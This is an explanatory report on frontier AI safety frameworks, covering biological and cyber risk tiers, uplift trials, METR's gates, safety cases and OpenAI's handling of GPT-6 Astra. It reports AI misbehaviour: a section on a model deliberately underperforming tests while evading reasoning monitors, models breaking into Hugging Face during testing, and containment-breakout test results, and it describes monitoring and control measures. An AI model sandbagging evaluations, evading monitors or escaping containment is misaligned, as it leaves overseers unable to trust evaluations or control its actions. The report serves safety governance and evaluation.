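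### The "cannot rule out" rule

By 2025 the leading models were passing many of the tests that had previously provided reassurance, and developers had to decide what to do without proof either way. When Anthropic applied its policy to Claude Opus 4, it explained that a model needed the stronger safeguards if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not certain the model posed a severe bioweapons risk but had not ruled it out.

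The rule makes sense because missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic, which is much worse than what unneeded safeguards do, which is cost money and block some biologists' legitimate questions. In the worked example above, an unprotected model added 50 expected deaths a year. Even if a developer thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that its model was that capable, releasing it unprotected would add 5 expected deaths a year, five times the limit in the example.

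Under this rule, saying that a model has reached a tier means that the developer's tests no longer show that it hasn't. When this happens depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. The developer also has to decide how far below the threshold a model must be to count as not having reached it. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

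### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most informative test was its uplift trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times the control score. Every participant made at least one critical error.

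Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic considered too close to the 2.8 limit to rule the tier out. The company was also cautious in using these figures, because a written plan is a much weaker test than real laboratory work.

Caution was justified because the groups were so small. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6, a range that includes both cut-offs. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

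The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, scored over five attempts | Below 50% rules the tier out; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Passed, as an earlier Claude model had |
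| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Anthropic's specialists found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. These results better support Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the tier than a claim that the model had reached it. Anthropic had at least compared people with and without the model. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for Anthropic and for none of the six other developers it covered.

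### ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better, so a series of small improvements could move a model past it without any single one looking decisive. Classifying the model as High despite this uncertainty guards against a moving baseline.

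ChatGPT Agent's test scores alone would not have settled whether it had reached the tier. It did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On ten questions that depended on searching the literature for obscure information, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 model. The seven outside experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

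That last finding fits poorly with a tier about novices, since it suggests that the people who would gain most were somewhat more skilled than the tier describes. OpenAI staff defended the decision as a precaution. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations".

Google DeepMind was the most explicit that it had not decided whether its model had reached a tier. The tier in question covered models that could significantly assist an actor with few resources, "resulting in a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". In August 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to trigger the early warning for this tier, but the company needed further study to determine whether the model had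 reached it. It added safeguards in the meantime. Experts had found the model's answers more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate. Google DeepMind withheld the details of its threat scenarios to prevent misuse, so outsiders could not check how much those answers would have helped such an actor.

### A tier defined by three uncertain cases

Later that August, METR defined its own example tier by reference to these three models. The definition is partly circular, because uncertainty about three models becomes a presumption about every later model with similar benchmark scores.

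This circularity would matter less if the benchmarks measured the danger, but the companies did not think they did. The three models also came close to three different thresholds, because the companies define their thresholds with different actors and baselines. METR's approach is still reasonable as a precaution, because if three competitors have found it prudent to protect such models, a fourth developer should have to explain why it doesn't. It is much weaker as evidence that a novice with the model could succeed. METR addressed the circularity by allowing later evidence to overturn the presumption, such as a laboratory study of uplift, and one such study was already under way.

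### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

Controlled studies of novices have produced very different results depending on whether the participants worked at a computer or a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and design tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI models and with only the internet. The researchers assigned another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to only one of these conditions.

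Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were either not getting the models' best answers or not trusting them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was limited by its small groups, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

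Active Site's laboratory trial, mentioned above, is the largest test so far of whether such answers help people do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

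Only five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the main measure. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI being a large hindrance or a considerable help. In percentage points, the interval runs from a decrease of about 10 to an increase of about 7.

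Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was larger, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the main result.

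Both studies used models from the same generation, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, so the type of work probably explains much of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some skills are easier to copy from a video. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI users lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

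### What a small effect means for a declared tier

The laboratory trial weakens the case that the 2025 models had reached a novice tier. Participants used Claude Opus 4, among other models, and it did not visibly help them finish. The upper end of both intervals is 2.62, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. METR had said that a laboratory study could overturn its presumption, so a developer could have cited this trial to argue that such a model was below the tier.

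Relying on that argument would have been risky, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had eight weeks and little practice with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. A determined attacker might be more persistent, but would also need to obtain materials and a working laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

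Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the safeguards should probably stay. But no affordable trial can exclude a small rise in the chance of success, and a small rise can matter if the weapon is deadly enough. A developer that demands certainty before relaxing safeguards can therefore add them but never remove them. It could avoid this by stating in advance what result would lift the safeguards, such as a trial of a given size in which the top of the uncertainty interval for uplift stays below a given value. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 could have been that value, but the company had not said that a laboratory result below it would be enough.

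The other difficulty is that such trials are slow. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new leading models came out during it. The trial, which cost $1.9 million, took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The author therefore proposes large trials about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks still indicate what developers think they do. Between trials, some models would be released with too little protection. That may be tolerable if the company can tighten the safeguards later, but not if it has published the weights.

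### Where newer models stand

In its recent system cards, Anthropic expresses less doubt than before about whether its models have reached the novice tier, and more about whether they have reached the tier above it. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its tier for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its tier for novel ones. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In July, it reached the same decisions for Claude Opus 5. It judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it fell short of CB-2, though with "some uncertainty".

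The exact wording of a tier matters a lot in close cases. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but placed it below CB-2 because that tier now requires a model to substitute for a rare specialist. The same finding might have put the model in CB-2 under the wording Anthropic had replaced a month earlier, which was about assisting teams backed by experts.

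OpenAI applied its High tier for biology to GPT-5 in August 2025 and again wrote that it had no definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model that reached the company's top tier for cybersecurity, does not mention a biological tier.

In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, so their result cannot show that Mythos 5.1 gives equally little help. It does show that a high score on a written test is weak evidence of success at the bench, so there is still reason to be cautious about any finding that rests mainly on such scores. A new trial with novices would be of little use for CB-2. Researchers would have to study teams of experts working on new problems, but such teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

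### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests assume the model is trying to do well. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer could then place it in too low a tier. Removing the safeguards addresses refusals, but the model could still give poor answers on purpose.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately score low on tests without being detected, in experiments where researchers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. The experiments don't show that the model tends to do this unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. The ability is still a serious problem because developers rely on low scores to rule out a tier, and this most informative result is much less reassuring if a model can fake it. High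 scores are harder to fake, so this is another reason to leave a wide margin below the threshold. Developers can also train a model further on a task to see whether its score jumps suspiciously, or look for scores that fall below the trend of earlier models. OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to examine models that do not depend on reading their reasoning.

### Adding tests of behaviour

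A capability test shows what a model could do, but some researchers also want to measure what it tends to do. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that would use both measures to decide which models regulators should classify as posing systemic risk under the AI Act. It is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the proposal does not represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren argues that a very capable model is not always very risky, and that a less capable one may still be dangerous if it readily assists with an attack.

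Because thorough testing is expensive, Vanschoren proposes two stages. Every general-purpose model would go through a fairly cheap check of its general abilities, along with tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored highly, showed warning signs or were intended for sensitive fields such as medicine would then face detailed safety benchmarks on weapons, cyberattacks and the other main risks. Expert groups would update the tests about every six months. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still immature and cover only some of the harms.

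The first stage could miss some models the proposal is meant to catch. A model with modest general ability but unusual strength in biology might never reach the weapons tests unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. Adding a quick biology test to the first stage would catch many of these models.

Safety benchmarks would be more useful for judging whether safeguards work than for deciding which of a developer's own tiers a model is in. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a benchmark may still have the knowledge to answer, and someone who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing. A good safety score could therefore support releasing a model through a monitored service, but it would be a poor reason to move it to a lower tier.

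## What a tier requires before training, internal use and release

When a developer decides that a model has reached a tier, or soon will, its safety framework sets conditions for continuing. These apply at up to three points: before or during training, before the company's own staff and software agents use the model, and before anyone outside the company gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safeguards in the same order. The company confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

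### METR's gates for chemical and biological weapons

METR's template is the easiest example to follow because it matches most safeguards to the stage at which the developer needs them. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient for the tier.

A developer would begin by filtering hazardous chemical and biological material out of the training data, to help keep the model from reaching the tier. Unlike most other safeguards, which control who can use the model's knowledge, filtering limits the knowledge itself, so it would still offer some protection if someone stole the weights. But users can supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model further on it. Where that could substantially raise a model's ability, METR suggests that the developer may need to check users' identities.

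The company needs SL3 security on RAND's scale before developing a model that reaches the tier. RAND grades security by the attackers it can withstand: amateurs at SL1, professional hackers looking for easy targets at SL2, criminal organisations and insiders at SL3, routine operations by the most capable states at SL4, and those states' top-priority operations at SL5. METR describes SL3 as enough to stop "most malicious attackers", which leaves out a determined government. METR would drop the strong security requirement for a model weaker than models anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

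METR lists no separate condition for internal use in this tier. Employees are few, the company knows who they are, and SL3 should already guard against insiders, so the omission is defensible for a danger that comes mainly from malicious outsiders.

External release has the most requirements. The company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced chemical and biological abilities, and it can send everyone else's requests on these subjects to a weaker model. It must use software and human reviewers to monitor for attempts to make weapons, and ban the people responsible. It must train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and it may not publish the model's weights.

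METR requires these protections to withstand thousands of hours of attempts by hired testers to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around the safeguards in general rather than for a single question. For the cyberattack tier, it asks only for "best-effort" refusals and filters.

Even if testers find no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours of this test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 1,000 hours (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, five groups of attackers who each spent 200 hours a year would together find about one a year. This assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers and don't share what they find. If one of them published a jailbreak, every other attacker could use it until the company fixed it.

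### Where other tiers place their gates

| Tier | Before or during development | Before internal use | Before external release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: chemical and biological | SL3 security | No separate condition | Identity checks, monitoring, tested refusals and filters; no open weights |
| METR: cyberattack | SL3 security | No separate condition | Identity checks, monitoring, best-effort refusals and filters |
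| METR: AI research | SL3 security or higher; disclosure of the model's abilities to government, safety organisations and the public | Limits on the model's access, oversight of its work, and an approved safety case | Monitoring of customers who use it to speed up AI development |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | "High" security controls | No separate condition | "High" safeguards against misuse |
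| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | "High" security controls | "High" safeguards against misalignment, if use is on a large scale | "High" safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: Critical, all categories | Halt until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards and security | Covered by the halt | Covered by the halt |

OpenAI sets requirements for two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI published these rules in April 2025, it had not worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, so the rules required it to stop developing any Critical model until it had. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. GPT-6 Astra has since become the first model that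 OpenAI classifies as Critical.

Under the EU Code, a company judges at every stage whether the risk is acceptable. The Code has no fixed list of safeguards for each level. By METR's account, if any single risk or the combined risk is unacceptable "or may soon be", the company stops developing, releasing or using the model until extra safeguards make the risk acceptable. If the model is already on the market, the company restricts, withdraws or recalls it. The company then repeats the whole assessment before going ahead.

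The two approaches could lead to different decisions about a model that a company uses internally. Suppose a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and the company's scientists use it for six months before release. OpenAI's rule requires strong security during those months but no safeguards against misuse. Under the Code, the company would have to judge whether even this internal use was acceptable. The Code's rule is broader, but OpenAI's is easier to check, because an outsider can at least ask whether the company had the required safeguards in place when they were due.

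OpenAI adopts the Code's language in the framework it wrote for regulators. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development, internal use and deployment. If the risk is not acceptable, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards, but it doesn't say that it would also stop development or internal use. Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

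Some models can avoid most of this process. METR would allow lighter testing, as the Code does, for a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model" and has no other changes that could materially increase the risk. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, but METR makes an exception for models on the market before 10 July 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the company could in principle use it as a reference, even though METR uses Opus 4 as a marker for its biological tier. A new model would still need comparable safeguards, because any difference in them that could raise the risk would disqualify it.

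### Why higher tiers have earlier gates

At OpenAI's High level, the main biological danger comes from large numbers of novices, who can use the model only once it is widely available, so it makes sense to place most of the safeguards just before release. At the Critical level, one expert might be enough to cause the harm. A single theft of the weights would give that person access without the company's filters and identity checks, which are part of the service rather than the model. The weights are worth stealing as soon as the model is capable, which may be months before release and possibly before training has finished.

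Internal use is risky because a company gives its newest models access to its own code and computers, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. A model that can attack networks could do so from those computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

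Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of staff used it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access. The episode suggests that a company can't expect to find every problem before internal use, which supports treating internal use as a separate gate, with a small group of users at first.

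A tier could require a company to adopt safeguards like METR's for AI research and sabotage before using a model internally. The company would give the model only the permissions it needs, log and review the model's changes to code and data, and keep humans in charge of high-stakes decisions. Testers would then try to get around these controls.

Some of these measures require substantial computation. OpenAI now uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it covered. OpenAI requires the system whenever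 its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing.

### Gating a model before its abilities are known

A weakness of a gate before training is that the company can't yet test the model. METR's template requires SL3 security "before developing a model that reaches this risk tier", so the company has to judge in advance whether a model will reach the tier. It has to rely on a forecast, tests of unfinished versions, or a warning level set below the tier, such as Google DeepMind's alert threshold.

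METR suggests quick tests at set points during development, such as at each doubling of "effective compute", at the end of each later phase of training, and before new teams or tools get access to the model. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as additional computation. Tests at each doubling can be far apart, since the last doubling accounts for half of a training run. A model could be safely below a tier at one test and well above it at the next.

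The later phases of training make this harder. OpenAI's 2025 framework revision noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A company that tested only when computation doubled could miss such a jump, so METR's additional test points are important. OpenAI is more flexible about timing. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will choose a point during development for a formal assessment.

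In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A company that chooses safeguards based on a forecast of a model's capabilities will leave out safeguards it needs when the forecast is too low.

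The EU Code requires a company to forecast when its models will reach the next tier. METR's template for this forecast has blanks for early, middle and late estimates (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and the assumptions behind them. The company could draw on surveys and outside forecasts as well as its own. OpenAI's public summary of its EU framework contains no such dates, though the full version may.

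A forecast's 10th-percentile date is more useful for planning than its median. Suppose a company needs 18 months to improve its security, and it forecasts a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within 10 months and a 50% chance within 24. If it waits six months to start, it has about an even chance of being late. Even if it starts at once, the chance is well above 10%, and it can avoid that risk only by being ready to delay training. Forecasts in this field have also been wrong by years. One model matched a team of virologists on a laboratory test about five years before most surveyed experts expected it.

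A company can rely less on forecasts if it applies the same requirement to every large training run, whatever tier it expects the model to reach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a partial version of this, calling for structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. This takes more work, since some of those models will turn out to be harmless, but it means the safeguards are checked even when the company's forecast is wrong.

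### When the remaining risk is low enough

To pass a gate, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. For misuse, the company can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. It must make at least one of these arguments for each plausible known route to severe harm.

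OpenAI measures each safeguard against a target. For example, it might count how many accounts testers can open without detection, or how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak. This improves on the company's earlier method of repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI came to regard that method as flawed because a model that refuses test questions may still answer someone who asks more cleverly.

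But OpenAI's framework gives no values for these targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair for "sufficiently minimize", which no result could clearly violate. It applies less to OpenAI's promise to write a report and submit it for review, since an employee or auditor could check whether that happened.

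Anthropic's scaling policy uses another standard, a "strong argument" that the risk is low enough. This emphasises the quality of the reasoning and evidence, whereas "sufficiently minimize" emphasises how much risk remains. A company needs both low risk and good evidence of it, because it could have good evidence that a risk is still too high, or only weak evidence that it is low. Neither phrase specifies how low the risk or how strong the argument must be.

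A safety case is a more demanding way to make such an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes one as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "offering this model through our service does not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack", then divides it into smaller claims about filters, monitoring, identity checks and theft, and supports each with evidence. A reviewer can then see which claim is weakest and what would follow if it were false.

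Whether a model meets the limit can depend on whether its safeguards fail independently. In the worked example above, an unprotected model added 50 expected deaths a year and the limit was one. Filters that stop 90% of the additional risk leave 5 expected deaths. If monitoring independently stops 90% of what gets past the filters, 0.5 remain and the model passes. But if the methods that get past the filters also evade the monitoring, the figure stays at 5 and the model fails. Testing the filters and monitoring separately would give the same results in both cases, so testers also have to attack them together.

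*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. For a model in its AI research tier, METR would require a safety case before internal use, arguing that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI progress. METR admits that methods for building and criticising safety cases are limited, especially for these risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

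A weak safety case could be worse than admitting doubt if its neat structure persuades people that the question is settled. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI's training guidelines address this. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the team that wants to train the model must respond. If a later discovery, such as a new security vulnerability, could invalidate the argument, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

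### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

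The person who accepts the risk is therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success. An advantage is that one person is clearly accountable, and the board provides a check. But that check works only if the board learns of a problem and acts on it, which may not happen until the model is in use. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and report suspected violations.

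OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines give more people the power to stop a training run. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety argument, and each can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the leaders of a run are held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it announced them. A veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI.

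These arrangements need staff who can do the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' early policies and found that all of them intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI currently commits to arranging outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it judges that the release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". It may also ask independent experts for their opinions, but does not have to.

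METR's template is stricter. Outside evaluators must test a new model unless it is similar to one already found safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody must increase its safety margin. After release, outside assessors get free access to the most capable version and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. For the AI research tier, a third-party organisation must also approve the safety case before internal use, which is the only point in the template where an outsider's refusal would block a model.

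Regulators have a smaller role in the decision to release a model. Under METR's version of the Code's rules, the company sends a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market, but does not have to wait for an answer. If it gives its reasons for going ahead in an interim report, it can send the full one up to 15 business days later.

### What happens to the casualty figure

METR's tier concerns weapons that could kill more than 100 people, but none of the conditions for passing a gate include that number. The developer has to show that testers found no universal jailbreak and that the model would not "unacceptably" help people make weapons. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a figure of more than 50 deaths, but its test for accepting a risk refers only to the "scale and probability of harm". The safeguards standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the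 term "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Without an acceptable probability, however, that figure does not determine how strong the safeguards must be.

The original justification still determines which dangers have gates, and it helps explain why METR demands more thorough testing against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. It also supports the ban on publishing the weights, because a company cannot recall them after an attack.

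The death toll could have more influence on how strong safeguards must be. In the worked example, safeguards had to remove 98% of the additional risk to bring 50 deaths a year down to one. When 1 successful attack in 100 started an epidemic that killed a million people, the unprotected model added about 550 deaths a year, and safeguards would have to remove 99.8% of the risk to meet the same target. The acceptable remaining share of the risk falls from 2% to about 0.2%, although the novice's chance of success is the same. A developer who took the death toll seriously would therefore test its filters about ten times as hard against the epidemic. The published frameworks contain no rule requiring this.

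## How OpenAI handled the first model in its top tier

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical tier in August 2026, when it was still developing GPT-6 Astra. The model reached the tier for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it 27 days after first warning that it might reach that tier.

### From the first warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments.

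A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no help from people, it can build working zero-day exploits against "many hardened real-world critical systems", for flaws ranging from minor to severe. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out, from start to finish, "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given "only a high level desired goal". A model could presumably meet the second condition using publicly known flaws, as long as its strategy was new.

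OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI told reporters it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

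On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many smaller jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety research first. The halt began after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. It confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security professionals.

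### Evidence that Astra was Critical

The most direct evidence came from a test by OpenAI's own security experts, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and developed working attacks on both. It needed 29 hours for the browser, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, because the first version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and did not name the products.

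Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

| Test | Run by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
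|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular, an outside security company | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Breaking out of software like OpenAI's own containment tools | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Attacking a hardened corporate network | UK AI Security Institute | 11 of 12, with the last test cut short by an unrelated fault | 0 of 12 |

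Irregular's results don't fully support OpenAI's finding. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But the two sets of tests used different targets and conditions. For instance, OpenAI gave Astra web access and let up to 64 copies work together, while Irregular gave it no access to the public internet. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's account of the expert tests describes only two.

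OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met, though its summary is closest to the first. The best outside evidence for the second came in December, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported the UK institute's results from its most demanding cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks. The institute wanted to know whether AI could mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network, which is close to the wording of the second condition. OpenAI therefore seems to have been right to classify the model as Critical, even though the public evidence in September fell short of the definition. Waiting for full proof would have left Astra with weaker protection in the meantime.

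Astra was in lower tiers for the other tracked dangers. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI judged that it had not reached High for AI self-improvement.

### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI set out to stop attackers from using Astra and to stop Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To guard against attackers, it trained the model to refuse more reliably and added software that checks conversations and blocks dangerous answers.

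On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% and 53.9% to 64.1%, so chance does not explain the difference. But OpenAI had generated the prompts to get past its earlier models, which makes the older model look worse than it would in normal use. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra could not have passed those just by training on that attacker's prompts.

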